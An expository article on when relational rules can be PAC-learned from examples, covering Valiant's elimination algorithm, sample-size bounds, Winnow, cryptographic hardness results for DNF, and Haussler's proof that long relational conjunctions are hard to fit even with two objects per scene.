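# When relational rules can be learned from examples with provable guarantees

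## What it means to learn a relational rule with a guarantee

A relational rule states how facts about several objects bear on another fact about them. "If one person insults another, whoever likes the victim will take revenge on the insulter" is such a rule. People can write these rules by hand. Researchers in computational learning theory, a branch of theoretical computer science, study when a machine can learn them from examples instead, and how much assurance a proof can give that the learned rules are right.

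The field takes its basic definition of learning from *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), in which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant defined learning as acquiring a program by any means other than explicit programming. He wanted to find out which concepts a machine can learn in a feasible number of steps. His results in that paper concerned yes/no facts that don't refer to objects, and he left open whether so simple a language is enough for general knowledge, so relational rules are the obvious next thing to try.

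### A scene and a rule

Valiant (2026), in *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models*, uses a small story: Bob insulted Joe, Sue likes Joe, and Sue took revenge on Bob. Written as a list of facts, it becomes

Insulted(x, y), Likes(z, y), Revenges(z, x), Bob(x), Joe(y), Sue(z).

The letters stand for the three objects. Each word in front of a bracket is a *relation*, and the number of objects it takes is its *arity*. Likes has arity 2, and the names count as relations of arity 1. Order matters, since Likes(z, y) records that Sue likes Joe, but not whether Joe likes Sue. The whole list of objects and facts is a *scene*. The term comes from research on toy worlds of blocks. Haussler (1989), in *Learning Conjunctive Concepts in Structural Domains*, took it from Patrick Winston's 1975 work, where the standard example was an arch made of two posts standing apart that both support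 a third block.

The revenge *rule* covers every scene: for every x and z, if there is a y such that Insulted(x, y) and Likes(z, y), then Revenges(z, x). The letters are now *variables*, which can stand for any object. The variable y occurs only in the condition, after "there is", so the scene must contain an object that makes the condition true. In the story that object is Joe, and the rule picks out exactly one of the six ordered pairs of different people, Sue and Bob.

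Removing the relation names from the condition leaves the pattern "there is a y such that B(x, y) and C(z, y)", with B and C blank. Such a pattern is called a *schema*, and Valiant lists six examples, starting with B(x). (Database theorists use "schema" to mean the list of relation names.) A rule can also join several filled-in schemas with "or", and usually has to, because Valiant reads a learned rule as an approximate equivalence. The condition should hold roughly when revenge occurs and fail roughly when it does not, and people take revenge for more than one reason.

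Most learning algorithms expect a table with one row per example and one column per yes/no attribute. A medical record fits this format, with columns for attributes such as fever and cough, but a scene fits badly. With three objects, the three arity-2 relations of the story need 27 columns, one for each relation and ordered pair, and with a thousand objects they need three million. The numbering of the objects is also arbitrary, but a learner that finds a pattern in the columns for objects 1, 2 and 3 learns nothing about the same pattern in objects 4, 5 and 6. Haussler calls the two settings "attribute-based" and "structural" domains.

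### Probably approximately correct

An example for the revenge rule consists of a scene, a pair of objects in it, and a label that records whether the first took revenge on the second. *On the non-efficient PAC learnability of conjunctive queries* (ten Cate, Funk and colleagues, 2022) sets up relational examples this way, with a database as the scene. The rest of the definition is the same with or without objects, and the version below follows *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025).

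A target rule f from a class C of possible rules labels the examples, and the learner is given C but not f. The examples are drawn independently from a probability distribution D, which can be any distribution and is also unknown to the learner. From m labelled examples, the learner computes a hypothesis h, whose error is the probability that h and f disagree on a new example from D. The algorithm is a *PAC learner* (probably approximately correct) for C if, for every f in C, every D, and every ε and δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ it outputs a hypothesis with error at most ε. An efficient learner must also run in time polynomial in the size of the examples, the size of the target, 1/ε and 1/δ.

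The parameter ε cannot be zero because the sample may miss a rare case, and δ cannot be zero because the whole sample may, by bad luck, be unrepresentative. The distribution can be arbitrary, but it must be the same during learning and afterwards. Servedio illustrates a change of distribution with an animal that learns in the savannah which plants are good to eat and then finds itself in a rain forest.

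The other assumption is that some rule in C produces every label. Real people do not take revenge that consistently. Agnostic learning drops this assumption and asks only for a hypothesis nearly as good as the best rule in C, but it is much harder computationally. Servedio reports a proof that an efficient agnostic learner for plain conjunctions would yield an efficient ordinary learner for "or"s of conjunctions of any length. The fastest algorithm in the survey for that second problem takes time exponential in roughly the cube root of the number of attributes.

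Valiant's original 1984 definition was slightly different. His learner saw only positive examples, could ask an oracle about any other case, and had to output a rule with no false positives. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) proves that some classes of rules are PAC learnable but not learnable in this original sense. One such class contains the rule that accepts everything and the rules that accept everything except a single point. A PAC learner can accept everything until it sees a counterexample. Valiant's learner fails because it would have to search exponentially many points for the exception before it could rule out a false positive.

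### How many examples

Suppose the learner chooses from a finite set H of rules and always outputs one that agrees with all its examples. Then

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

examples are enough, whatever the distribution. Kanade (2017), in *Consistent Learners, Occam's Razor*, proves it in a few lines. Call a rule bad if its error is at least ε. A bad rule agrees with one random example with probability at most 1 − ε, and with m independent ones with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them survives the whole sample is at most |H|·e^(−εm). Require this to be at most δ, take logarithms, and the bound drops out. Objects and relations play no part in the argument, so it carries over to relational rules unchanged.

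Now some numbers. Take a vocabulary of 100 relations of arity 2, and let the learner fill the two blanks of the revenge schema in any way, which gives 100 × 100 = 10,000 possible conditions. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 the bound comes to 20 × (9.21 + 4.61), or 277 examples. The same calculation for some larger classes:

| Allowed condition | Size of H | Examples sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| One filled schema, 100 relations | 10⁴ | 277 |
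| One filled schema, 10,000 relations | 10⁸ | 461 |
| "Or" of up to three, 100 relations | at most 10¹² | 645 |
| "Or" of any number, 100 relations | 2^10,000 | about 139,000 |

The bound depends on |H| only through its logarithm, so a vocabulary a hundred times larger less than doubles the number of examples required. *Learning in Predicate Logic* (Železný, 2011) shows more generally, for sets of rules, that ln|H| is polynomial in the size of the vocabulary if each rule has at most a fixed number of conditions and each condition at most a fixed number of symbols. The bound is useless for a learner that merely stores its data. Such a learner fits every sample, but the set of lists it might output is far too large.

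An error bound of 0.05 can also mean little when the relation is rare. If only one pair of people in a hundred has a revenge between them, the rule "nobody ever takes revenge" has error 0.01 and meets the bound. Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, avoid this by giving positive and negative examples separate distributions and requiring a small error on each. For polynomial-time learning the two definitions are equivalent, since one can always ask for a smaller ε. To get 95% of the true revenges right in this case, ε has to fall to 0.0005, which raises the number of examples needed from 277 to about 27,600.

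When H is infinite, the *VC dimension* (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) replaces ln|H|. It is the size of the largest set of examples that H can label in every possible way. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues proved in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* that every learner needs at least on the order of (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + d) examples for a class of VC dimension d, which is close to the known upper bound.

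Ten Cate and colleagues show that relational conditions of unlimited length have infinite VC dimension, even when the vocabulary is just one relation R of arity 2 and one property P. They construct n scenes, each a chain of n objects linked by R, and in the i-th scene every object except the i-th has P. A condition that follows the whole chain and requires P at certain positions is false in the i-th scene exactly when i is one of those positions. So for every n, some condition produces each possible labelling of the n scenes. No fixed number of examples is enough to learn every rule in such a class, though a number that grows with the length of the target rule may be.

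### Finding a rule and checking it

The bound assumes that the learner can find a rule that fits the examples. Finding one takes time, and so does checking a given rule against a given scene. Either can take an enormous amount of time even when there are few examples.

Checking a rule against a table only requires reading the row, but checking a relational rule can take much more computation. In a scene with N objects, finding every pair to which the revenge rule applies means trying every x, y and z, which is N³ combinations, or a million for a hundred objects. That is manageable, but each further variable multiplies the work by N. For a condition of the form "there are twenty people who all know one another", a naive search through a hundred people must consider 100²⁰ = 10⁴⁰ combinations. Better search methods help only to a point, because for conditions of unlimited length the checking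 problem is *NP-complete*, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to verify. To keep checking feasible, Haussler limited the number of objects per scene, while Železný limited the number of conditions per rule. With at most k conditions and n facts in the scene, the search tree has about n^k nodes at worst.

The *fitting problem* is to find a rule that agrees with all the examples. For a single filled schema this is trivial by brute force, since testing 10,000 candidates on 277 examples takes under three million checks. For "or"s of up to three filled schemas, brute force takes more than 10¹⁴ checks. Valiant found a far faster method in 1984, but its output may be an "or" of thousands of conjunctions, so the bound in the last row of the table applies and the method needs more examples.

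Learning a rule can take far more computation than the number of examples would suggest. Servedio notes that polynomially many examples are enough to learn any function computed by a small Boolean circuit, relational or not, if the learner is allowed an exponential search for the circuit. Haussler reached a similar conclusion about conjunctions over scenes: a reasonable number of examples is enough, and the obstacle is computation.

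### What the learner may output

A *proper* learner must output a rule of the same form as the target rule. In *prediction*, the learner may output anything that answers new cases quickly, such as an arbitrary program. The difference matters to anyone who wants to reason with the learned rules, because a person can read a properly learned rule and a reasoning system can use its conclusion as a premise of another rule. An arbitrary program may allow neither, even if it predicts well.

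The textbook case involves no objects, only n yes/no attributes, and the target is an "or" of three conjunctions over them. Pitt and Valiant showed in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* that proper learning is infeasible even with two conjunctions, under an assumption explained below. Yet every "or" of three conjunctions is equivalent to an "and" of many "or"s with three entries each, which is easy to fit. Kanade compares the sizes of the two classes, which are at most 2^(6n) for the first form and at most 2^(8n³) for the second. For n = 20, with ε and δ as before, the bound gives 1,756 examples for the first class and about 887,000 for the second.

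As ten Cate and colleagues explain, if a class is predictable, so is every smaller class inside it, because the same predictor works for it. Proper learnability does not always carry over, because a smaller class gives the learner fewer forms in which to express its answer and may therefore be harder to learn. So a proof that some simple rules are not properly learnable does not show that richer rules aren't, unless the proof covers them separately.

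### What "hard" means

No one can yet prove that learning a reasonable class is computationally hard. If P equalled NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly could also be solved quickly, then fitting would be easy for all such classes, and the bound would guarantee that they are learnable. Every hardness theorem therefore rests on an assumption, and some of these assumptions are stronger than others.

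Hardness results for proper learning are usually stated as "hard unless NP = RP". RP is the class of problems that a fast randomised algorithm can solve with one-sided error: its "yes" is always right, and its "no" is wrong with limited probability. Pitt and Valiant's argument connects RP to learning. Suppose we want to know whether any rule of the allowed form fits 50 labelled examples. We can run the proper learner on random draws from those 50, with ε = 0.01. A rule that gets one of the 50 wrong has error at least 0.02, so if a fitting rule exists, the learner will probably output one, and a quick check confirms it. An efficient proper learner therefore solves the fitting problem in RP. If that problem is NP-complete, all of NP would be in RP, which hardly anyone believes. For the "or" of three conjunctions, Servedio presents the proof that fitting is as hard as colouring the nodes of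 a network with three colours so that no link joins two of the same colour.

The argument requires that a rule can be checked against the examples quickly and that the shortest fitting rule is of reasonable length. Ten Cate and colleagues point out that researchers often assumed both, sometimes with mistaken results, and that relational conjunctions of unlimited length have neither property. Their own proof avoids this problem by using only tree-shaped scenes.

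This argument fails for prediction. A learner free to output any program can fit any consistent set of examples, so its success is no evidence that a rule of the right form exists. Kearns and Valiant used cryptography instead. In a public-key cipher, anyone can encrypt, but only the owner of a secret can decrypt. An eavesdropper can therefore encrypt messages of her choice and collect as many pairs of ciphertext and message as she likes, which are labelled examples of the decryption function. If she could learn that function from them in any form, she could decrypt other people's messages. A learning problem is "as hard as breaking a cipher" if an efficient learner for it would break a cipher such as RSA in this way. The results hold even for a learner that does only slightly better than guessing.

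These theorems rule out more than those that assume only NP ≠ RP, but they also rest on a stronger assumption, because a fast randomised algorithm for all of NP would break the ciphers too. More recent proofs assume that it is hard to recognise that large random systems of constraints have no solution. Servedio recounts that one such assumption, from 2014, turned out to be false soon after it was published, although later results by the same method rest on weaker assumptions that have held up.

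Valiant had already noticed the connection with ciphers in 1984. He concluded that if a machine can learn only fairly simple concepts in one step, a teacher has to build complicated concepts out of simple ones, choosing, naming and ordering the intermediate steps "in the manner of a programmer". On that view, the limits of learnability determine how complicated a concept a machine can learn without a person doing part of the work.

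## 1984–1985: rules with few variables and few conditions can be learned

Valiant's 1984 paper also describes a class of simple concepts that a machine can provably learn in one step. In one of its two forms, the class consists of the *k-DNF formulas* (DNF is short for "disjunctive normal form"), which are "or"s of any number of conjunctions, each with at most k yes/no conditions. In 1985 he extended the result to conditions about objects, using the same short algorithm.

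### Striking out conjunctions

Fix k and a set of n attributes. The learner

1. lists every conjunction of at most k conditions, where a condition is an attribute or its negation;
2. goes through the negative examples and strikes out every conjunction that is true in any of them;
3. outputs the "or" of the conjunctions that remain.

The target is an "or" of some of the listed conjunctions. The target's conjunctions are all false in every negative example, so the learner never removes them, and its output is true wherever the target is true. The output is also false in every negative example of the sample, because the learner has removed every conjunction that was true in one. The output is therefore a k-DNF formula that agrees with the whole sample, so the bound from the previous section applies. If the list had N conjunctions at the start, there are 2^N possible outputs, and ln|H| is N ln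 2, or about 0.69N.

Valiant instead proved the result by counting strikes. The current list errs only by accepting a negative example, and the learner then strikes out at least one conjunction, which can happen at most N times. As long as the error on negative examples is at least 1/h, each new negative example has a chance of at least 1/h of causing a strike. He showed that 2h(N + ln h) negative examples are enough to use up all N strikes with probability at least 1 − 1/h. He gave the argument for the mirror image of k-DNF, an "and" of short "or"s, which can be learned from positive examples alone, and added in a sentence that k-DNF needs only negative ones.

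If the labels are correct, the learned rule never rejects a case that it should accept, so a revenge rule learned this way can err only by predicting revenge where there is none.

The list has fewer than (2n)^(k+1) conjunctions, which is polynomial in n for a fixed k. But the exponent grows with k, and much of the later work is about whether that growth is necessary.

### The same proof with objects

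Valiant (1985), in *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions*, allowed the conditions to be relations. Each conjunction has at most k relations over at most r existentially quantified variables. His Theorem 3.1 carries over the earlier proof unchanged, because that proof requires only that each conjunction be true or false in a given scene and that there be finitely many conjunctions.

This also solves the problem of the arbitrary numbering of objects. The learner still builds a table, but its columns are conditions such as "x insulted someone whom z likes", which mean the same in every scene however the objects are numbered. The columns depend heavily on one another, since that condition can be true only if "x insulted someone" is also true. The guarantee still applies because, as Servedio points out about the same trick without objects, it holds for every distribution, including that of the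 new columns.

The story of Bob, Joe and Sue can be worked through with only the relations Insulted and Likes. The variable z stands for the possible avenger, x for the person who may suffer the revenge, and y for one further person. Two relations over three variables give 2 × 3² = 18 conditions, and 1 + 18 + 153 = 172 conjunctions of at most two of them, including the empty one, which is always true. The scene contains one positive pair (Sue and Bob) and five negative ones. Joe took no revenge on Bob, although Bob had insulted him, so the learner rules out "there is a y whom x insulted". Sue took no revenge on Joe, although she likes someone, so "there is a y whom z likes" is also ruled out. The five negative pairs eliminate 26 conjunctions. Of the 146 that remain, 145 are true of no pair in the scene ("x insulted himself" is one), and the other is the revenge condition.

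After one scene, the output is right about all six pairs. But any of the 145 untested conjunctions may cause a false alarm in the next scene, and the learner needs most of its examples to eliminate these conjunctions.

Now take ten relations of arity 2, again with three variables and at most two conditions, none of them negated. There are 10 × 3² = 90 conditions, and the number of conjunctions is

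1 + 90 + (90 × 89)/2 = 4,096.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 10 × (4,096 × 0.693 + 3.0), or 28,422 examples. In a scene with 20 people, testing one conjunction on one pair means trying 20 values of y. The whole run therefore takes at most about 2.3 billion tests, which a computer can do easily.

The count of 4,096 is slightly too high because some conjunctions are equivalent. For example, "x likes z" and "x likes z, and there is a y whom x likes" mean the same thing, because z can serve as y. If all three variables stand under "there is", so that the rule is about the scene as a whole, many conjunctions differ only in their variable names, and merging those leaves 731. In general, p relations of arity a over r variables give p·r^a conditions and at most (p·r^a + 1)^k conjunctions of up to k conditions. For fixed a, r and k, this bound is polynomial in the size of the vocabulary.

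The 28,422 examples must be independent draws. A scene with twenty people has 380 ordered pairs, but these pairs share the same people and quarrels, so labelling all of them does not provide 380 independent examples.

### Examples with errors in them

A single wrong label can make the elimination algorithm fail. If Sue takes revenge on Bob and nobody records it, the learner removes the correct condition, and no later example can restore it.

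The 1985 paper has a version that tolerates a limited rate of errors. Servedio describes its error model, now known as *malicious noise*, in which each true example is replaced with probability η by an arbitrary one that an adversary chooses to do as much damage as possible. The natural remedy is to remove a conjunction only if the share of examples that are negative and make it true exceeds some threshold. Only errors can make a correct conjunction true in a negative example, so it survives if errors are rarer than the threshold. A wrong conjunction that survives can add roughly the threshold to the error of the output, and thousands may survive, so the threshold cannot be much higher than ε/N. With the numbers above, that is about one bad example in 41,000.

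Servedio reports that Michael Kearns and Ming Li later showed that no learner can get its error below ε if the rate of malicious errors exceeds 2ε/(1 + 2ε), which is one in six for ε = 0.1. Kearns and Li also found a general method that turns any efficient learner into one that tolerates some errors. It runs the learner many times on fresh samples and keeps the output that does best on further examples. If the learner needs s examples and the error rate is about ln(s)/s, a sample is free of errors with probability about 1/s, so a few times s runs will probably include one with an error-free sample. A learner that needs 28,422 examples can tolerate roughly one error in 2,800, and one that needs fewer examples can tolerate a higher rate.

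Randomly flipped labels are much less harmful. If a learner needs only estimates of how often something is true in the examples, it can cope with any flip rate below one half, because random flips distort these frequencies predictably. "Or"s of listed conjunctions can be learned this way.

The hardest case is agnostic learning, in which no rule of the allowed form need fit the examples. In *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas*, ten Cate (2026) records that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm that must output an "or" of given attributes can guarantee noticeably better accuracy than a coin toss on its sample. This holds even when some "or" is wrong on only a tiny share of the examples. The result concerns the worst possible data. Real samples may be easier to learn from, but Valiant's guarantee doesn't extend to them.

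### Fewer examples for short rules

Servedio mentions an information-theoretic argument that the number of examples has to grow like n to a power proportional to k, so no learner can do much better than the elimination algorithm on the class as a whole. The number has to grow this fast because the target may contain thousands of conjunctions. But people probably take revenge for only a handful of reasons, and a learner should be able to take advantage of that.

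Ten Cate defines *attribute-efficient* learning by the number of examples it needs, which may grow polynomially with the size of the target but only with the logarithm of the number of attributes. The classic algorithm is Winnow, which Nick Littlestone published in 1988. In a simple version, the learner starts each of the N conjunctions with a weight of 1 and predicts "yes" when the weights of the conjunctions that are true in the example add up to at least N. It changes the weights only after a mistake. If it wrongly predicted "no", it doubles the weight of every conjunction that was true in the example. If it wrongly predicted "yes", it sets the weights of the true conjunctions to zero.

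Suppose the target is an "or" of s conjunctions. Each wrong "no" doubles the weight of at least one of them, and their weights never fall to zero, because no conjunction of the target is true in a negative example. Once such a weight reaches N, the learner answers "yes" whenever that conjunction is true, so the weight can double at most log₂N times (rounded up). There are therefore at most s·log₂N wrong "no"s. Each wrong "no" adds less than N to the total weight, and each wrong "yes" removes at least N. The total starts at N and cannot become negative, so wrong "yes"es outnumber wrong "no"s by at most one. The learner therefore makes at most 2s·log₂N + 1 mistakes.

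For three conjunctions out of 4,096, the bound is 2 × 3 × 12 + 1 = 73 mistakes, however long the sequence of examples. The elimination algorithm may make thousands. To get a PAC guarantee, the learner can continue until one set of weights has classified 73 examples in a row correctly (this number matches the mistake bound only by coincidence), which takes at most 74 × 73 = 5,402 examples.

Winnow reduces the number of examples needed but not the computation time, because it has to update thousands of weights after a mistake. It outputs a weighted vote of up to 4,096 conjunctions, which counts as prediction rather than proper learning.

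A greedy method avoids this drawback if the learner has the whole sample. It first eliminates conjunctions as before. It then picks the remaining conjunction that is true in the most positive examples, sets those examples aside, and repeats until no positive examples are left. The three target conjunctions together cover all the positive examples, so some remaining conjunction always covers at least a third of the positive examples not yet set aside. With m examples, the method therefore makes at most 3·ln m picks, rounded up. The output is short enough that 1,944 examples suffice, and it contains at most 23 conjunctions.

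| Relations, variables, conditions | Conjunctions listed | Elimination: examples | Winnow: mistakes | Greedy: examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 3, 2 | 4,096 | 28,422 | 73 | 1,944 |
| 10, 4, 2 | 12,881 | about 89,000 | 85 | 2,302 |
| 10, 3, 3 | 121,576 | about 843,000 | 103 | 2,840 |
| 100, 3, 2 | 405,451 | about 2.8 million | 115 | 3,259 |

The last two columns assume a target with three conjunctions, and all columns use ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. With a vocabulary ten times larger, the greedy method needs less than twice as many examples. But it has to go through all 405,451 conjunctions, so for short rules running time replaces data as the limit.

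### Conjunctions of any length

All these methods begin by listing the conjunctions, which is possible only if the length limit k is small. Without a limit, there are 3^n conjunctions over n attributes, and the learner would have to find good ones without listing them all.

The 1985 paper ends with a proof that it is NP-hard to find a single conjunction that is true in a given share of the positive examples and in none of the negative ones. Pitt and Valiant, who later strengthened the result, call such a conjunction a rule of thumb. Suppose there are n positive examples, and the i-th lacks only attribute i. Each attribute added to the conjunction then makes it false in exactly one more positive example. The conjunction excludes a negative example only if it contains an attribute which that example lacks. The learner must therefore find the smallest set of attributes that includes at least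 one missing from each negative example, and that problem is NP-complete. So the greedy method fails at its first step when conjunctions can have any length. The difficulty is worse with objects, and it appears even in scenes with only two.

A learner that may output any program does not need to find such conjunctions, so this proof leaves open whether it could learn *unrestricted DNF formulas*, in which both the number of conjunctions and their length may grow polynomially with n. In 1984 Valiant called the mirror-image question "tantalizing because of its apparent simplicity". Learning DNF became a standard measure of difficulty, and 1990s results on logic programs often show that a problem is "as hard as learning DNF". Leaving out negation does not make learning DNF easier, since one can treat each negated attribute as a new attribute.

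The best algorithm for arbitrary distributions is still the one Adam Klivans and Rocco Servedio published in its final form in 2004. They proved that an "or" of s conjunctions over n attributes (a DNF formula) always agrees with the sign of some polynomial of degree about n^(1/3)·log s. The learner treats every product of that many attributes as a new attribute and finds the coefficients by linear programming, which takes time exponential in roughly the cube root of n. With 1,000 attributes, ignoring constants and logarithms, the degree is 10 and there are more than 10²³ products. According to *Low-Degree Learning from Localization Schemes* (2026), nobody has improved the time bound in over two decades. Improving it would require a different idea, because Minsky and Papert showed in 1968 that some DNF formulas require a polynomial of degree about n^(1/3).

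There is also growing evidence that no fast algorithm exists, even for a learner that may output any program. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, 2026) summarises the earlier results. In 2016 Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz showed that learning DNF is hard if recognising unsolvable random systems of constraints is hard. Proofs of this kind turn each constraint into an example and each possible solution into a rule. The learner must predict the labels well if they come from a real solution, but no program can predict random labels well, so the learner's accuracy reveals which case it is. The result applies even when the number of conjunctions grows only slightly faster than log n.

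Daniely and Vardi reduced that number in 2021. Their assumption concerns *local pseudorandom generators*, functions that stretch a short random string into a longer one that looks random, even though each output bit depends on only a few input bits. Under this assumption, learning is hard whenever the number of conjunctions grows with n, however slowly. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) gives a sharper form of the result, in which for any fixed power t, some constant number of conjunctions is too many for a fast learner with n^t examples. This fits with the old algorithm for a fixed number of conjunctions, whose running time is n to a power that grows with that number.

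Unlike these results, Vardi's own theorem, from November 2026, covers the formulas with short conjunctions to which Valiant's algorithm applies. It assumes that *learning with errors* (LWE) is hard, meaning that no algorithm can quickly tell noisy linear equations with a common hidden solution from random numbers. Much of modern cryptography relies on this assumption. The proof builds on the cipher argument of Kearns and Valiant. Decrypting an LWE cipher normally requires the whole ciphertext, so Vardi adds large tables to each ciphertext. Anyone can compute these tables, which contain the partial results for every possible value of each piece of the key. The owner of the key then only needs to look up one entry per table, always in the same places. Decryption therefore depends on a small number κ of the many attributes, and any function of κ attributes is an "or" of at most 2^κ conjunctions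 with κ conditions each.

It follows that fast learning is impossible once k, the number of conditions per conjunction, grows faster than log log n · log log log n, which itself grows extremely slowly. For k-DNF formulas with k in this range, up to about log n, Valiant's running time of n^O(k) is optimal up to a factor of at most log k · log log n in the exponent. The same holds for relational conjunctions, because yes/no attributes are a special case of relations. Vardi leaves open whether fast learning becomes impossible as soon as k grows at all.

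Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a hardness assumption that solving a certain kind of constraint system with n yes/no variables takes time exponential in n. An internal Claude model found the algorithm, and the proof has a version in the proof checker Lean. Any result about learning that relied on the hypothesis has lost its support. The DNF results above rest on other assumptions. Vardi's assumption is the most similar because it also excludes algorithms that take time 2^o(n), but its n counts unknowns that are large numbers. Writing its equations in yes/no variables takes many more than n of them, so the new algorithm does not directly contradict the assumption.

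DNF is easier to learn if every combination of attributes is equally likely, because a conjunction of 20 conditions is then true about once in a million examples and the learner can ignore it. Servedio cites a method based on this that takes time n^O(log(n/ε)). DNF is also easier to learn if a teacher labels any case the learner makes up. With such queries, *Faster exact learning of k-term DNFs* (2025) gives an algorithm for "or"s of k conjunctions whose running time is polynomial in n and in roughly 2^√k. All earlier methods needed 2^k. The algorithm uses a variant of Winnow on an enlarged list of attributes. *DNF Learning via Locally Mixing Random Walks* (Alman, Nadimpalli and colleagues) uses queries to produce a list of candidates that contains a conjunction of the unknown formula, in time only slightly more than polynomial. For relational rules, the teacher would have to label scenes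 that the learner invents.

### Which connectives a learner can handle

k-DNF limits the length of the conjunctions. One can also ask what happens if formulas may be as long and as deeply nested as one likes but use only certain connectives. Ten Cate answered this in September 2026 for every finite set of connectives, largely by assembling and completing older results.

Formulas that use only "and", only "or", or only exclusive "or" (true when exactly one of its two parts is true) are learnable. Exclusive "or" formulas can be learned by solving linear equations, but nobody knows whether they can be learned quickly from few examples when the target is short, or quickly when some labels are randomly flipped. Assuming that certain ciphers are secure, formulas built from any richer set of connectives can't be learned, even by a learner that may ask queries and output any program. This includes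 formulas whose only connective is "at least two of these three".

Finding a formula that fits the data is still easy for every set of connectives, but with a rich set the formula may merely store the sample. The VC dimension is at most n + 1 for the three learnable kinds of set and exponential in n for all others.

k-DNF formulas use both "and" and "or", a combination that this classification puts among the unlearnable ones. They escape because they may not nest the two freely. "And" occurs only at the bottom and joins at most k attributes, so once the learner has listed the conjunctions and treats them as attributes, "or" is the only connective left.

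Reasoning produces nested formulas when the conclusion of one rule becomes a condition in another. If rules can be chained to any depth, the whole chain computes a formula in which "and" and "or" can alternate any number of times. Under the same assumptions, no efficient learner can learn all such formulas from examples that show only the final conclusion. An efficient learner can still learn each rule in the chain separately if the examples also show the intermediate conclusions.

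## 1989: long conjunctions are hard to find even with two objects per example

The elimination algorithm of 1984 and 1985 starts from a list of short conjunctions, so it doesn't help when a concept's definition is long. Haussler's 1989 paper studied whether a learner can find one long conjunction about several objects without such a list. The learner probably can't if it sees only labelled scenes and has to output the conjunction itself. The proof uses only two objects per scene.

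### The arch as a conjunction

Haussler writes Winston's arch as a statement about a whole scene: there are distinct objects x, y and z such that x and y are posts, z is a lintel, x and y each support z, and x and y stand apart. A scene satisfies the rule if some three of its objects meet all these conditions, regardless of what other objects it contains. Without the word "distinct", the statement "there are x and y such that x is square and y is red" would hold in a scene that contains only one red square.

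Haussler allows at most k objects per scene, which keeps checking rules feasible, but he sets no limit on the number of conditions in a rule. In the previous section, k was the limit on conditions. Two conditions on the same attribute of the same object merge into one, so with three objects, 100 attributes and 100 binary relations, a rule has at most 900 conditions, 100 for each object and 100 for each of the six ordered pairs of objects.

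Such rules would be easy to find if every scene contained a single object. The learner would collect every condition that holds in all the positive examples and test the resulting conjunction on the negative ones. This is the most specific conjunction that covers the positive examples, so if it wrongly accepts a negative example, so does every other conjunction that covers the positive ones. The method fails when scenes contain two objects.

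### A logic puzzle in six scenes

Haussler's Theorem 1 shows that the fitting problem, deciding whether any rule of this form agrees with a set of labelled scenes, is NP-complete. This holds even if each scene has exactly two objects, every attribute is yes/no and there are no relations between the objects. The proof translates *satisfiability*, the standard NP-complete problem, into scenes. A satisfiability problem is a list of clauses, each an "or" of variables and negated variables, and the task is to choose truth values that make every clause true.

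Take two variables, p and q, and the clauses "p or q" and "not p or not q". The solutions are the assignments in which exactly one variable is true. The translation uses four attributes, named p-true, p-false, q-true and q-false, and six scenes:

| Scene | One object has | The other object has | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all four attributes | all four attributes | positive |
| 2 | all four attributes | none | positive |
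| 3 | all but p-true | all but p-false | positive |
| 4 | all but q-true | all but q-false | positive |
| 5 | p-false, q-false | p-false, q-false | negative |
| 6 | p-true, q-true | p-true, q-true | negative |

Suppose some rule fits all six scenes. Because of scene 1, it cannot require an attribute to be absent. It also cannot put conditions on two different objects, because one of the objects in scene 2 has no attributes. So the rule has the form "there is an object with the attributes in S". Scene 3 rules out an S that contains both p-true and p-false, and scene 4 does the same for q. For the rule to reject scene 5, S must contain p-true or q-true, which is the clause "p or q". For it to reject scene 6, S must contain p-false or q-false, which is the other clause. Only two sets remain, {p-true, q-false} and {p-false, q-true}, which are the puzzle's two solutions.

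Haussler turns a satisfiability problem with n variables and t clauses into n + 2 positive and t negative scenes over 2n attributes. A fast algorithm for finding rules that fit these scenes would therefore solve every satisfiability problem quickly.

Learning is hard here because the learner doesn't know which object plays which part. The rule in this example describes a single object, so if a teacher had pointed to the right object in each positive scene, the learner could have collected the attributes those objects share. Without the pointing, scenes 3 and 4 each have two candidates, and with n variables there are 2^n combinations.

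The same ambiguity makes the version-space method (Tom Mitchell, 1982) impractical, because the method stores all the most specific and most general rules that fit the data. Haussler constructs 2n + 2 scenes that are consistent with 2^n rules, none more general than another, so the method would have to store them all. For n = 50, that is 102 scenes and more than 10¹⁵ rules.

In the revenge example, the label names the avenger and the person who suffers the revenge, and leaves only the victim open. Even one open object can make the rule hard to find. According to ten Cate and colleagues, Jörg-Uwe Kietz proved in 1993 that proper learning is hard even if the example marks one object and the rule describes one other object linked to it, provided the vocabulary of properties can grow. So a rule such as "people suffer revenge if they insulted someone who is ...", with a long description in place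 of the dots, is hard to find when people insult more than one person.

### Few examples, too much searching

So conjunctions of this kind are not properly PAC learnable unless RP = NP (Haussler's Proposition 2). Pitt and Valiant's argument from the first section applies because the limit on the number of objects keeps the rules short and quick to check.

The obstacle is the time needed to find a rule, not the number of examples. With 100 yes/no attributes and exactly two objects per scene, a rule can require each attribute of each object to be present or absent, or ignore it, so there are at most 3²⁰⁰ rules. Although that number is more than 10⁹⁵, the bound from the first section requires only 2,228 examples for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Any rule that fits that many examples is probably accurate, no matter how the learner found it. Haussler also proves that, with a somewhat larger sample, a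 rule that is wrong on less than a fraction ε/2 of the examples probably has error at most ε, even if some labels are wrong or no rule of this form is exactly right. The learner can therefore trust a heuristic search when it succeeds and can tell when it has failed, but no one can guarantee that it will succeed in reasonable time.

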